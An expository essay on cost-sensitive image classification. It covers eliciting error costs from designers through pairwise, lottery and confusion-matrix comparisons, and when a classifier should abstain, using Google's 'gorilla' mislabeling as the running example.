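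A tree can change the label only when no label has a probability above 0.5. Suppose the system gives "rose" a probability of 0.4, "bus" 0.35 and "car" 0.25, with a distance of 1 between the two vehicles and 2 between either of them and the rose. The expected cost of "rose" is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. For "bus" it is 0.4 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.05, so the system prints "bus". The photo probably shows a vehicle, and the tree lets the system use that fact. Karthik and colleagues note that modern networks are often confident enough to give their top label a probability above 0.5, so such costs change few labels.

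They suggest that later work could learn how much each branch of the tree should count. A designer's answers might supply those weights. If every fork splits at least two ways, a tree with 1,000 labels has fewer than 2,000 branches to weight, compared with 999,000 separate costs. However, if the cost of an error is the total weight of the branches between the two labels, it is the same in both directions, so the argument about switching still applies. To protect people in Alciné's position, the designer would have to add asymmetric costs to those the tree gives.

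### Milder mistakes, but more of them

Researchers have also struggled to improve classifiers with tree-based costs. The organizers of the main ImageNet competition dropped their hierarchical measure after 2011 because it ranked the entries in the same order as simpler measures. Bertinetto and colleagues found that well-known networks from the following years made far fewer mistakes than earlier ones, but that their mistakes were about as severe.

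To fix this, they built the tree into training. On a set of 608 ImageNet categories, the standard network mislabeled 31.58% of the pictures, and its mistakes had an average height of 6.97. One of the new methods lowered the average height to 6.58 but mislabeled 37.24% of the pictures. Out of 10,000 pictures, the standard network would make 3,158 mistakes with a total cost of about 22,000. The new one would make 3,724 with a total cost of about 24,500, so it was worse by the tree's own costs even though its average mistake was milder.

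Karthik and colleagues counted the mistakes at each level of severity and found that, at such settings, the number of serious mistakes stayed about the same while the number of mild ones rose, which lowered the average severity. Bertinetto and colleagues had reported a small but real gain at gentler settings on photos of 1,010 species. When Karthik and colleagues repeated the comparison with a better-trained standard network, none of the earlier methods clearly beat it.

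*Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) repeats the criticism of averaging over mistakes alone. It also objects to averaging over all pictures, because that mainly rewards a classifier for making fewer mistakes of any kind. This objection seems weaker, because the average over all pictures is the average cost of the system's decisions, and a designer who believes the costs should want it to be as low as possible. If the result looks wrong, the costs are more likely to be at fault than the averaging.

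### Describing errors by a few features

A designer can also describe each error by a few features and assume that its cost is a weighted sum of them. Three features might be how insulting the error is to someone in the photo, how dangerous it is if a user relies on it, and how inconvenient it is, each scored from 0 to 1. Labeling a person "gorilla" might score 1, 0 and 0.2. Labeling a poisonous mushroom edible might score 0, 1 and 0.3. If the designer says that the first error is worse, the weight on insult must be larger than the weight on danger plus a tenth of the weight on inconvenience. The answer narrows down the weights, which determine the cost of every error in the table.

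Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, work out how many answers this takes. They assume that the features are known and that the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. They distinguish between predicting the person's answers to new questions and recovering the weights. A classifier that computes expected costs needs the weights, or something close to them, because expected costs depend on how much worse one error is than another.

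In passive learning, the system receives answers about pairs that it didn't choose. Ge and colleagues show that if the person never makes a mistake, the system can learn to predict new answers from a number of examples that grows with the number of features and the required accuracy. The number of examples needed doesn't depend on how many errors are in the table.

Human answers are less reliable than that, especially when two errors are almost equally bad. The guarantee fails with this kind of noise because the pairs might all be near-ties, where each answer is hardly better than a coin flip. The number of answers needed then grows exponentially with the desired accuracy. If the pairs are spread widely enough over the possible combinations of features, good prediction again requires only a manageable number of answers.

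Recovering the weights can be impossible even with perfect answers and unlimited data. Ge and colleagues imagine a source of pairs in which one option always scores higher on every feature. Everyone gives the same answer whatever their weights, so the answers contain no information about the weights. Russell's sample question is probably close to this. Misclassifying a person as an animal is more insulting than misclassifying a dog as a cat, and it is probably at least as dangerous and inconvenient. The system would therefore learn nothing from the answer about how to trade insult against danger.

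In active learning, the system chooses the pairs, so it can pick ones for which the remaining possible weights imply different answers. Ge and colleagues' method does this with a binary search. It picks a pair whose answer will rule out about half of the remaining range of one weight, discards that half, and repeats until the range is small enough. With m features and a permitted error of ε in the weights, it needs on the order of m × log(√m/ε) questions. For ten features and an error of 0.01, this expression is about 83 (with logarithms to base 2), so a designer could probably finish in ten or twenty minutes.

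When answers are noisy, the method asks each question many times and takes the majority answer. This makes sense when many people answer independently. But one designer asked the same question ten times will most likely remember the first answer and repeat it, including any mistake in it.

The method also needs a pair of options for every combination of features the search requires, and real errors may not supply one. The system could make up an error with the right scores, but the designer might find it meaningless. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017), in *Active classification with comparison queries*, mention earlier experiments in which algorithms that could use too wide a range of questions did poorly in practice, and they point out that a human has to answer the questions.

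Their results show how much these savings depend on assumptions. Applied to errors, their task would be to sort n errors into tolerable and intolerable by asking whether an error is tolerable and which of two errors is further from the dividing line. If a weighted sum of two numerical features determines the answers, about log n questions are enough. With three features, the worst case needs a number of questions proportional to n, which for a full cost matrix again means hundreds of thousands. The number falls to roughly log n if the feature values have short descriptions, such as yes or no, or if no error lies very close to the dividing line. A designer can meet the first condition by choosing simple features.

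### A harm that no feature describes

A weighted sum can assign too small a loss to the gorilla error even when the features look sensible. Suppose the designer uses only two features: whether the photo shows a person, and whether the assigned label is an animal. Labeling a person "bus" gets the first weight, labeling a dog "cat" gets the second, and labeling a person "gorilla" gets the sum of the two. But the combination is what makes the label an insult, which is far worse than two minor mistakes added together. The designer has to add a feature for a person labeled as an animal, and another for labels that people have used as racial insults.

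The second of these would be worth having because it would apply to "gorilla" but not to "butterfly", a distinction that a single cost for "person as animal" can't make. It would also cover every such word in the vocabulary without a separate question for each. A designer could compile the list from reference works on offensive language. Features seem to be the best of these ways to shrink the table for harms that somebody has already described.

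The jungle gym error is the harder test. A designer who had thought only about insults, danger and inconvenience would have given a concentration camp labeled "jungle gym" the same scores as a disused factory with that label. The model then assigns both errors the same cost, and more answers about the weights can't separate them. If the system happened to ask about this pair, the designer would call the first error much worse every time. A consistent answer where the model predicts a tie is good evidence that a feature is missing. However, thousands of pairs may have identical scores, and nothing in the model indicates which of them to ask about.

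## What an answer reveals and which questions reveal more

The photo in the earlier example has a posterior probability of 0.9 for "gorilla". The system asks its designer whether calling a person a gorilla is worse than calling a gorilla a person, and the designer says yes. If r is again how many times worse the first error is, the answer shows that r is above 1. But the system should print "person" only if r is above 9. A designer whose r is 2 and a designer whose r is 10,000 both say yes, but the system should print "gorilla" for the first and "person" for the second.

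The answer alone isn't enough to change any label the system would print under uniform loss. When the probability of "gorilla" is below 0.5, uniform loss and every r above 1 give "person". When it is above 0.5, some values of r above 1 give "gorilla" and others give "person". Even if a designer ranked all 999,000 errors among 1,000 labels, the costs could still be 1, 2, 3 and so on or 1, 10, 100 and so on, because both lists have the same order.

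Ordinal information gives only the order of things, while cardinal information also shows how far apart they are. For example, the finishing order of a race is ordinal, and the runners' times are cardinal. A classifier needs cardinal information because it can't compute expected losses from ranks alone.

An ordinal answer can still change a label if the system already has beliefs about r. Suppose it starts by treating 0.5, 2 and 20 as equally likely values of r, so the average is 7.5 and it labels our photo "gorilla". The designer's yes rules out 0.5, which raises the average to 11 and switches the label to "person". The switch depends on the guess of 20, which came from the system and not the designer. If the starting guesses had been 0.5, 2 and 5, the same yes would have left the label unchanged.

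### Trade-offs and lotteries

The most direct way to learn r is to ask how many gorillas labeled "person" would be as bad as one person labeled "gorilla". But Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2019) point out in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* that people are often inaccurate when giving absolute values. The system can instead ask whether one person labeled "gorilla" is worse than nine gorillas labeled "person". For a photo with a 0.9 probability of "gorilla", the answer is enough to choose the label.

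A few such questions also narrow down r for other photos. Suppose r lies somewhere between 1 and 10,000. The system first asks whether one insult is worse than 100 harmless mistakes. It then asks about 1,000 if the answer is yes, or 10 if the answer is no. The highest remaining value of r is 100 times the lowest after the first answer, 10 times after the second, about 3.2 times after the third, and about 1.8 times after the fourth. Four such questions therefore reveal far more about r than any number of questions about which error is worse.

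Asking designers to compare different numbers of errors assumes that losses add up, so that 100 minor mistakes are 100 times as bad as one. A designer may disagree. One gorilla filed under "person" is a nuisance, but a hundred such errors could make the search feature useless. If people are labeled "gorilla", the first case may cause most of the public outrage and the second may add less.

Questions about lotteries avoid this assumption. The system could ask whether the designer would rather accept one harmless mistake for certain or a 1% chance of one insult. If the designer prefers the certain mistake, 0.01 × r is more than 1 for them, so r is above 100. The two options seem equally bad when the probability of an insult is 1/r. Printing a label on an uncertain photo is also a lottery. For our photo, "gorilla" has a 10% chance of being an insult, and "person" has a 90% chance of being a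 harmless mistake. A designer who chooses between the labels knowing only these probabilities has answered a lottery question, and past decisions of this kind provide the same information.

Lottery questions rest on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is. A loss is a utility with its sign reversed. As Chen and Liu (2026) state the theorem in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, a person acts to maximize expected utility if and only if their preferences between lotteries meet four conditions. The person must be able to compare any two lotteries (completeness) and must not prefer A to B, B to C and C to A (transitivity). Mixing the same third lottery into both options must not reverse a preference (independence). If one outcome lies between two others, some mixture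 of the best and the worst must be exactly as good as the middle one (continuity).

Continuity is the condition a designer might plausibly reject here. If they won't risk the insult at all, no matter how many harmless mistakes the risk would prevent, they have no finite r. The system would then print "gorilla" only when it was completely certain, which in practice means never. Such a designer would block the label, as Google did, but a designer with a very large finite r could do the same.

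### Choosing between whole classifiers

The system can also show the designer how often two classifiers make each error and ask which one is better. Suppose both have labeled the same 1,000 photos:

| | People labeled "gorilla" | Gorillas labeled "person" |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 10 | 20 |
| Classifier B | 2 | 100 |

Classifier B produces eight fewer insults than classifier A but 80 more harmless mistakes. A designer who prefers B has an r above 10, because 8 × r must exceed 80, and one who prefers A has an r below 10. Choosing between the classifiers is a trade-off question that resembles a real product decision. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues note that companies already do something similar when they show two versions of a product to different groups of users and keep the version that does better.

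A confusion matrix is a table of how often a classifier makes each kind of correct and incorrect decision. With two labels it has four entries, but the number of photos of people and the number of photos of gorillas are fixed, so the two counts above determine the other two. Metric elicitation is a family of methods that recover a person's cost ratios from their choices between confusion matrices. The 2019 paper introduced it, using the example of a doctor who judges cancer classifiers.

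The method assumes that the doctor scores a classifier by a weighted sum, with weight w on healthy patients it clears and 1 − w on cancers it catches. Each false alarm then lowers the score by w and each missed cancer lowers it by 1 − w, so a missed cancer is (1 − w)/w times as bad. If w is 0.125, it is seven times as bad.

The best classifier for this doctor raises the alarm when the probability of cancer is at least the weight w. The method can therefore learn how much worse one error is than the other by finding the threshold the doctor prefers.

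As the threshold rises from 0, where the classifier flags everyone, it first stops flagging the patients least likely to have cancer. Clearing a patient improves the score if their probability of cancer is below w and worsens it if the probability is above w. So the score rises to a single peak at w and then falls. If the doctor prefers a threshold of 0.25 to one of 0.5, the peak can't be above 0.5, so the method can discard all higher values of w.

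The search runs as follows:

1. Start with thresholds from 0 to 1. Mark the two ends, the midpoint and the two quarter points, and compute the confusion matrix for each of the five thresholds on test data.
2. Ask the doctor to compare each threshold's matrix with its neighbor's, which takes four questions.
3. If one of the two lowest thresholds comes out best, keep the lower half of the interval. If the midpoint comes out best, keep the middle half. If one of the two highest comes out best, keep the upper half.
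4. Repeat with the remaining interval until it is no wider than a chosen tolerance, then take its midpoint as the doctor's threshold.

For a doctor with w = 0.125, the first round keeps 0 to 0.5 and the second keeps 0 to 0.25. The third keeps 0.0625 to 0.1875, and two more rounds narrow this to about 0.109 to 0.141. The search stops there if the tolerance is 0.05, and returns 0.125 after 20 questions. Two of the four comparisons in each round don't involve the midpoint and matter only when the doctor's answers contradict each other. If the answers are consistent, the other two would be enough, for a total of ten questions.

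The number of questions grows with the logarithm of 1 divided by the tolerance, and Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate. Making the tolerance ten times smaller adds only three or four rounds. They also allow for wrong answers, but only when two matrices are nearly equal in value. The error in the weights grows with the square root of the largest difference in value that the doctor can misjudge. This error is also larger when few patients have probabilities near the doctor's threshold, because moving the threshold then barely changes the matrices the doctor compares.

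### Large ratios are hard to find this way

A tolerance that looks strict for a threshold can be very loose for a cost ratio. In the photo example, one designer's ratio of 100 corresponds to a threshold of 0.990 for the label "gorilla", and the other's ratio of 10,000 corresponds to 0.9999. With a tolerance of 0.05, the search ends for both designers with an interval from about 0.969 to 1, whose midpoint corresponds to a ratio of 63. The search returns 63 for every designer whose ratio is higher than that, even if all the answers are perfect. A system using this ratio would print "gorilla" at a posterior probability of 0.999, which is right for the designer whose ratio is 100 but wrong for the one whose ratio is 10,000.

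The search would need 14 rounds, or 56 questions, to place a ratio of 10,000 within a factor of two. The four trade-off questions above got closer because they halved the range on a scale of ratios instead of a scale of thresholds. More rounds may not help much, because thresholds of 0.9999 and 0.99995 give different confusion matrices only if some test photos have probabilities between them, and a small test set may contain none.

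The early tests didn't reach such ratios. Hiranandani's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*, reports tests in which a program answered in place of a person. The tests used 28 sets of weights, and the largest ratio among them was about 6. Each set can be written as an angle whose tangent is the ratio of the two weights. On a dataset of 19,020 cases, the search recovered all 28 angles to within 0.11 radians. When the true weights are equal, that puts the estimated ratio within about 25% of the correct value. If the true ratio were 10, the estimate could be anything above 4.7.

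### What ten people's choices implied

*Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) describes what it calls the first implementation of the method with real people. The study recruited ten subjects aged 25 to 28. Five said they knew nothing about machine learning. Five said they knew nothing about healthcare, two reported some knowledge of it, and three didn't answer. The results therefore show how educated young adults judge a cancer classifier, and doctors may judge it differently.

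The classifier used nine features of each patient to predict whether breast cancer was malignant. Ali and colleagues trained it on half of a public dataset of 699 cases and computed the confusion matrices on the other half. Subjects saw two matrices side by side, each as a flow chart and a bar chart with numbers out of 100 patients, and chose the one they preferred. After some practice with the charts, they completed the search with a tolerance of 0.05. They then compared 15 random pairs without being told that the search had ended. Agreement is the share of these 15 choices that the elicited weights predicted correctly.

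The weights imply these cost ratios:

| How many times worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm | Subjects | Agreement for each subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1 | 87% |
| 2.0 | 1 | 73% |
| 6.1 | 3 | 87%, 100%, 100% |
| 7.0 | 3 | 87%, 93%, 93% |
| 31 | 2 | 87%, 100% |

In interviews afterwards, all ten subjects knew which error was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse it was. They all named the same error, yet the highest elicited ratio was about 17 times the lowest. For a patient with a 10% probability of cancer, the classifier would raise the alarm if it used the ratios of two of the ten subjects. At 20%, it would raise the alarm with the ratios of eight of the ten.

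The individual ratios are less precise than they look in the table. Even with perfect answers, a result of 31 could mean any ratio from about 20 to 63, while a result of 1.8 means a ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. With only about 350 test cases, neighboring thresholds may also have produced identical matrices near the end of the search, in which case a subject could only guess.

Nine of the ten subjects had agreement above 85%, but Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline for comparison. Coin flips would match about half the choices, and would match at least 11 of 15 (the lowest result) about 6% of the time. A more demanding baseline would be a rule that always picks the classifier with fewer missed cancers. That rule needs only the ordinal answer and might also have predicted many of the choices. Without that comparison, the agreement figures aren't enough to determine how much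 the search added.

The subjects said that comparing two matrices was easier than stating the ratio directly. Ali and colleagues take this as further evidence for the method, though an easier question doesn't necessarily get a more accurate answer. They suggest asking future subjects to guess the ratio as well, to provide a baseline. The subjects also wanted to see the share of cancers caught and a description of how each error affects a patient, such as through expense or distress. The description matters more because, without it, two subjects may have pictured quite different consequences, which may explain some of the spread in the ratios.

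For Google's problem, showing results out of 100 photos would hide the error that matters, because an insult that occurs once in 10,000 photos would appear as zero for both classifiers.

### More than two labels

Hiranandani's thesis extends the search to many labels in two ways. The simpler one gives each true label a single weight for being classified correctly. It compares one reference label with each of the others in a separate binary search, so k labels need k − 1 searches. With 1,000 labels and 20 questions per search, that is about 20,000 questions.

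These weights ignore which wrong label the system prints. Calling a person a bus and calling a person a gorilla would have the same loss, so the method can't represent the distinction at the center of Russell's example. The questions are also strange, because to compare "person" with "bus", the designer has to judge classifiers that print only those two labels, whatever the photo shows.

The other method recovers a separate cost for each of the k² − k errors. The two-label search can't be used directly, because with more labels several confusion matrices may be equally good for the same costs. Hiranandani therefore asks only about matrices on the surface of a sphere that fits inside the set of achievable ones. On a sphere, each set of cost ratios has exactly one best point, so finding the designer's favorite point reveals the ratios. The method describes the point by a series of angles, adjusts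 one angle at a time by binary search while holding the rest fixed, and cycles through them until the result settles.

Such a sphere exists as long as the inputs carry some information about the labels. The method also assumes that the total cost is a weighted sum of the error frequencies. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) reports that this kind of search takes a number of questions proportional to the number of weights times the logarithm of 1 divided by the tolerance. At 20 questions per angle, one pass through the angles takes about 1,800 questions for ten labels and about 20 million for 1,000 labels. That is slightly more than the 18.5 million needed to rank the errors for 1,000 labels, but the result would include the ratios between their costs.

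A human designer couldn't answer these questions for 1,000 labels, because each confusion matrix would have 999,000 error frequencies to read. The center of the sphere is a classifier that guesses labels at random, so the designer might also have to choose between two nearly useless classifiers. The method seems more realistic with three or four labels, but the user study covered only two labels.

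A weighted sum also leaves out who suffers the errors. A hundred insults add the same amount to the loss whether they are spread over all users or all fall on Black users. The 2022 paper on quadratic metrics addresses this with a loss that can depend on squared differences between groups' rates. Its method treats the curved function as roughly straight in several small regions, runs the linear search in each, and combines the results. The number of questions is proportional to the number of unknown coefficients, which the paper proves is close to the minimum. Its experiments used simulated respondents.

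All these searches recover only ratios between errors. Weighing an error against a minute of the designer's time would require questions that include that minute as one of the outcomes.

### Comparing mistakes on several inputs

A confusion matrix counts all errors of one kind together, so it can't show that the same error is worse in one photo than in another. Bhatia, Bartlett and colleagues (2021), in *Agnostic learning with unknown utilities*, allow each input to have its own losses, with no formula connecting them. The system has to choose a decision rule from a limited set, and "agnostic" means that there may be no rule in the set that gets every input right.

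In their example, inputs come in three equally common groups, and each of two candidate rules is wrong about a different group. Both rules make the same number of mistakes, so labels alone don't show which is better. Asking which decision is better for a single input doesn't show this either. With two labels, the answer reveals only the right label for that input. With more labels, it can also reveal that mistaking a stop sign for a postbox is worse than mistaking it for a red signal, but not whether a mistake about the stop sign is worse than a mistake about a postbox.

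The system therefore has to ask about two inputs together, and whether it is better to get the first right and the third wrong, or the reverse. Russell's question about a dog and a person has this form. In the example, the two groups are equally common, so the system only has to learn which mistake is worse. If the first group were five times as common as the third, the system would have to ask whether a mistake about the third was more than five times as bad.

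In what Bhatia and colleagues call a k-comparison, the designer sees two sets of decisions for the same k inputs and says which set is better overall. The same input may appear many times, which turns the comparison into a trade-off question.

Their algorithm for two possible decisions first finds the right label for each sampled input, then the input where a mistake is worst. It then compares every other mistake with that one. With k = 128, the first question in each comparison is whether 64 mistakes on one input are worse than 32 of the worst mistake. The answer shows whether this mistake is more or less than half as bad as the worst. Each further answer halves the remaining range, so six answers give an estimate of the mistake's severity to within 1.6% of the worst mistake's severity. For 1,000 photos, these comparisons take 6,000 questions, and finding the labels and the worst mistake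 takes about 2,000 more.

Excess risk is how much worse the chosen rule does on average than the best rule in the set. Part of it comes from having only a limited sample of inputs, and part comes from not knowing the costs. The second part falls in proportion to 1/k, so doubling k halves it. Bhatia and colleagues prove that no method can beat this rate in the worst case. With single-input questions, the excess risk may never approach zero, however many inputs the system asks about. But if some rule gets every sampled input right, the costs make no difference and the second part is zero.

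The precision is again relative to the worst mistake. If an insult has a loss of 10,000, an error of 1.6% is about 156, so the system can't reliably distinguish a mistake with a loss of 1 from one with a loss of 100. Making k larger would help, but the designer would then have to imagine thousands of mistakes in a single question. At the extreme, the designer compares two complete classifiers photo by photo, considering a million predictions at once if there are a million images. Bhatia and colleagues point out that the human then does all the learning. They also warn that larger questions may get noisier and more biased answers, and leave measuring this effect to later research.

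### Learning from inconsistent choices

A binary search discards part of the range after each answer, so one early mistake can exclude the true ratio. Chen and Liu cite evidence that people repeat the same choice between risky options only about 75–85% of the time. If errors are independent and every question is equally hard, a consistency of 80% means that each answer is right about 89% of the time. All ten answers in a ten-question search would then be right only about 30% of the time. The real risk is probably lower, since people make most of their mistakes on close calls, where a wrong answer does less damage.

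Statistical models of choice treat a wrong answer as unlikely instead of impossible. In the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, each option has a score V, and the probability of choosing option i over option j is

P(i over j) = e^(Vᵢ) / (e^(Vᵢ) + e^(Vⱼ))

Two options with equal scores each have a 0.5 probability of being chosen, and the better option's probability approaches 1 as the gap between the scores grows. The same formula follows if a person adds a random error to each option's value and picks the higher total, as long as the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with one longer tail. Chen and Liu list limited attention, mood and misread questions as sources of such errors.

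In this model, even the question "which is worse?" provides some cardinal information, because the designer's answers vary more when the two losses are close. Suppose a harmless mistake has a loss of 1, an insult has a loss of 2, and the noise in the designer's answers has a scale of 1. The designer then calls the insult worse 73% of the time. If the insult's loss is 100 or 10,000, the designer calls it worse practically every time, so the frequencies can't distinguish between two large ratios. The inference also depends on the assumed noise distribution, and it fails if the designer repeats a remembered answer.

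Chen and Liu combine this kind of model with lottery questions. They choose the utility function and the amount of random error that together make the observed choices most probable. The utility function can take any form in which more is always better, each extra unit is worth no more than the one before, and utility never changes too abruptly. With these constraints, a computer can solve the problem efficiently, and Chen and Liu bound the error in the estimate for a finite number of answers.

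The paper's application is investment, where outcomes are amounts of money and these constraints make sense. The errors of a photo classifier have no such natural order, so most of the constraints wouldn't apply, and the designer would have to answer more questions to compensate. The paper's numerical tests used a simulated respondent whose errors were random. A designer who consistently misjudges small probabilities would make errors biased in one direction, and fitting more answers of the same kind wouldn't remove that bias.

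## When to ask, when to refuse and when to decide

Every question takes some of the designer's time, and the answer helps only if it changes what the system does. A system that doesn't know how bad an error is can also act on its best guess or leave the photo unlabeled. Russell suggests that this uncertainty might lead it to refuse to label some photos. That depends on how bad a refusal would be and whether the system can ask later.

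### Chow's rule

Abstention is the system's refusal to give a label. It has its own drawback, since a user can't find an unlabeled photo by searching for what it shows. Turney adds abstention to the cost matrix as an extra row, for cases too difficult for the classifier. The system then gives the label with the lowest expected cost, unless the cost of refusing is lower.

If every error has a loss of 1 and refusing has a loss of c, the system should refuse when its highest posterior probability is at most 1 − c. Below that cut-off, even the most probable label has an expected loss above c. Engineers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states it in this form. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) cites two of Chow's papers, one from 1957 on character recognition and one from 1970 on the trade-off between errors and refusals.

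With c = 0.2, the system prints a label only if its probability is above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system prints the label whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Probabilities therefore need to be accurate mainly near the cut-off.

Correct labels may also carry a loss. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives the general form, in which c is the extra loss from a refusal divided by the extra loss from an error, both relative to a correct label. If the loss is 5 for a correct label, 7 for a refusal and 15 for an error, then c is (7 − 5)/(15 − 5), or 0.2 again. The rule is still standard. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) uses it to define optimal refusal and proves that another approach, based on ratios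 of probability densities, can reproduce it for any refusal loss.

Suppose, as before, that calling a gorilla a person costs 1 and calling a person a gorilla costs r. If refusing costs c, the system should refuse when the posterior probability of "gorilla" is between c and 1 − c/r. If c is 0.5 and r is 100, it refuses between 0.5 and 0.995. If r is 1 instead, the two cut-offs meet at 0.5 and refusing never lowers the expected cost. A large cost ratio can therefore produce many refusals even when the designer has stated it exactly.

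### Why the average decides

The photo has a 0.9 probability of showing a gorilla, and the loss for refusing to label it is 0.5. The system assigns equal probability to r being 1 or 1,000, so the expected value of r is 500.5. The expected loss is 0.1 × 500.5 = 50.05 for "gorilla", 0.9 for "person" and 0.5 for refusing, so the system refuses, as Russell suggests.

Now suppose the designer has told the system that r is exactly 500.5. The three expected costs are the same as before, so the system refuses again, even though it is now certain about the costs. It refuses in both cases because the average is high, and the spread between 1 and 1,000 has no effect on the decision. Russell remarks that one can average out uncertainty about objectives unless more evidence can arrive, and this applies to refusals as much as to labels.

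Uncertainty about r can make refusals rarer. A system that treats r as certainly 1,000 refuses up to a probability of 0.9995 for "gorilla". If it also allows for r being 1, it stops refusing at about 0.999.

Still, in practice we can expect more refusals from a system that represents its uncertainty, because designers who have to enter one number will probably not enter the average of the values they consider possible. Someone who thinks r is between 1 and 1,000 might choose 32, which is 32 times the lowest value and about a 32nd of the highest. For a photo with a 0.99 probability of "gorilla", a ratio of 32 gives that label an expected loss of 0.32, so the system prints it. A system that keeps the whole range avoids the mistake of replacing it with its middle. It uses the average of 500.5, which gives an expected loss of about 5, so it refuses.

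The refusal also depends on the loss of 0.5 assigned to refusing. Some designers would say an unlabeled gorilla photo is about as bad as one labeled "person", since a search for gorillas misses both. If the loss for refusing is 0.95, the system prints "person" for our photo, at an expected loss of 0.9. Uncertainty about a terrible error leads to a refusal only when no harmless label has a lower expected loss than refusing.

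### What an answer is worth

The spread in r matters once the system can ask the designer. If the designer says that r is 1, the system prints "gorilla" at an expected loss of 0.1. If the designer says 1,000, it refuses at a loss of 0.5. The two answers are equally likely, so knowing the answer lowers the expected loss from 0.5 to 0.3. The value of the question is this reduction, 0.2 per photo of this kind, before subtracting the loss from asking. If the system already knew that r was 500.5, the average of 1 and 1,000, asking would have no value.

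| Posterior probability of "gorilla" | Decision without asking | Expected cost without asking | Expected cost with the answer | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | "person" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.6 | refuse | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | refuse | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | refuse | 0.5 | 0.255 | 0.245 |
| 0.9999 | "gorilla" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

The designer's answer wouldn't change the label at 0.4, where the system prints "person", or at 0.9999, where it prints "gorilla", so the system has no reason to ask in either case. If Google's classifier was as confident as 0.9999 about Alciné's photos, a system that considered ratios of up to 1,000 wouldn't have asked about them.

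By the system's own probabilities, the value of a question is never negative, because the system can always ignore the answer. But asking takes the designer's time. Suppose a question takes one minute, and losing that minute is as bad as labeling 60 gorillas "person". For photos with a 0.9 probability, asking reduces the expected loss by the equivalent of 0.2 of these errors per photo, so it makes up for the lost minute after 300 photos. Over 10,000 such photos, the reduction is equivalent to 2,000 errors, compared with 60 for the designer's time.

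The system could instead ask someone what the photo shows. Turney describes a learner that compares the expected cost of classifying a case itself with the cost of asking a teacher for the right label. For our photo, a correct label would save the whole 0.5, which is more than the 0.2 from an answer about costs. But it would save that for only one photo, and at this price a minute of someone's time costs more than any single label would save. An answer about r applies to every photo in which the system might confuse a person with a gorilla.

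Turney adds that a learner must know how much errors cost to decide rationally whether to pay a teacher for a given case. A system that is still learning those costs has to start with a probability for each possible cost, as the example does, and the value it calculates depends on those probabilities.

### Refusing for now

Uncertainty itself can justify a refusal if the refusal is temporary. Suppose the system assigns equal probability to r being 1 or 7. The average is 4, so the expected loss from printing "gorilla" is 0.4. Refusing permanently has a loss of 0.5, so a system that can't ask prints "gorilla", just as it would if r were certain to be 4.

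Now suppose the system leaves the photo unlabeled until the designer answers a question that evening, and the delay adds a loss of 0.05. If r turns out to be 1, the system prints "gorilla" at an expected loss of 0.1. If r is 7, printing that label would have an expected loss of 0.7, so the system refuses permanently at a loss of 0.5. The expected loss after the answer is 0.3, or 0.35 with the delay. Waiting is therefore better than printing "gorilla" immediately at 0.4, provided that the loss from asking the question is spread over enough photos. If r were already known to be 4, waiting would have no benefit.

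This seems the best defense of Russell's suggestion, but it limits the suggestion to cases where the system can ask and get an answer while the label is still useful. A photo library can usually wait a day for an answer, but an alarm on a factory machine often can't, and a refusal there may do as much harm as the worst error.

### Planning for the worst case

A minimax rule gives another reason to refuse. It chooses the decision whose highest possible expected loss is lowest, however improbable that loss is. Suppose the system gives r = 1,000 a probability of 0.1%, and otherwise r is 1. The average is about 2, so "gorilla" has an expected loss of about 0.2 and the usual rule prints it. In the worst case, the expected loss is 100 for "gorilla", 0.9 for "person" and 0.5 for a refusal, so the minimax rule refuses.

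However, a system that treated r as exactly 1,000 would make the same decision. The minimax rule simply uses the highest value on the list instead of the average. Adding a ratio of a million to the list would make the system refuse until the probability of "gorilla" reached 0.9999995, however far-fetched the designer considered that ratio. Somebody has to decide which ratios are too extreme to include, and that decision largely replaces the probabilities used before.

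The rule matters more when the possible costs conflict. Wang and Tang (2012), in *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs*, consider a classifier that has to serve several cost matrices, for example because experts disagree or people will use it in different circumstances. They look for the classifier that minimizes the highest total cost under any of the matrices. Their classifier chooses between two labels and cannot refuse.

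Wang and Tang first discard every matrix whose two error costs are both no higher than those of another matrix. For each remaining matrix, the total cost follows a curve that falls to a minimum and then rises as the classifier trades one kind of error for the other. The worst case at each point is the highest of these curves, so the smallest worst case must be at the minimum of one curve or where two curves cross. They prove that it is therefore enough to solve the problem for each matrix alone and for each pair. With 20 matrices, that means 20 single problems and 190 pairs.

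Wang and Tang tested the method on ten public datasets, with sets of 3, 5, 10 and 20 random cost matrices. They compared it with picking the best of the classifiers built for single matrices, and with training on all the matrices at once. On new data, their method had a significantly lower worst-case cost than each alternative in 36 of the 40 tests and was never significantly worse. On a mushroom dataset with 20 matrices, its average cost was about 2,040, against 4,269 for the single-matrix method and 6,114 for training on all the matrices at once.

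Those results are less informative than they look, because the method examines every classifier that the single-matrix method examines, plus more, so it could hardly do worse on the training data. Wang and Tang think training on all the matrices did badly because their implementation of it was weak, and they call the experiments preliminary. They also didn't test a classifier trained on the average of the matrices, a comparison a designer would need to choose between the two rules. Even the minimax classifier may not require the system to be uncertain. Wang and Tang assume that the available trade-offs form a convex curve, and in that case, by a standard theorem of decision theory, the minimax classifier is also optimal for some weighted average of the matrices. A designer could enter that average as fixed costs.

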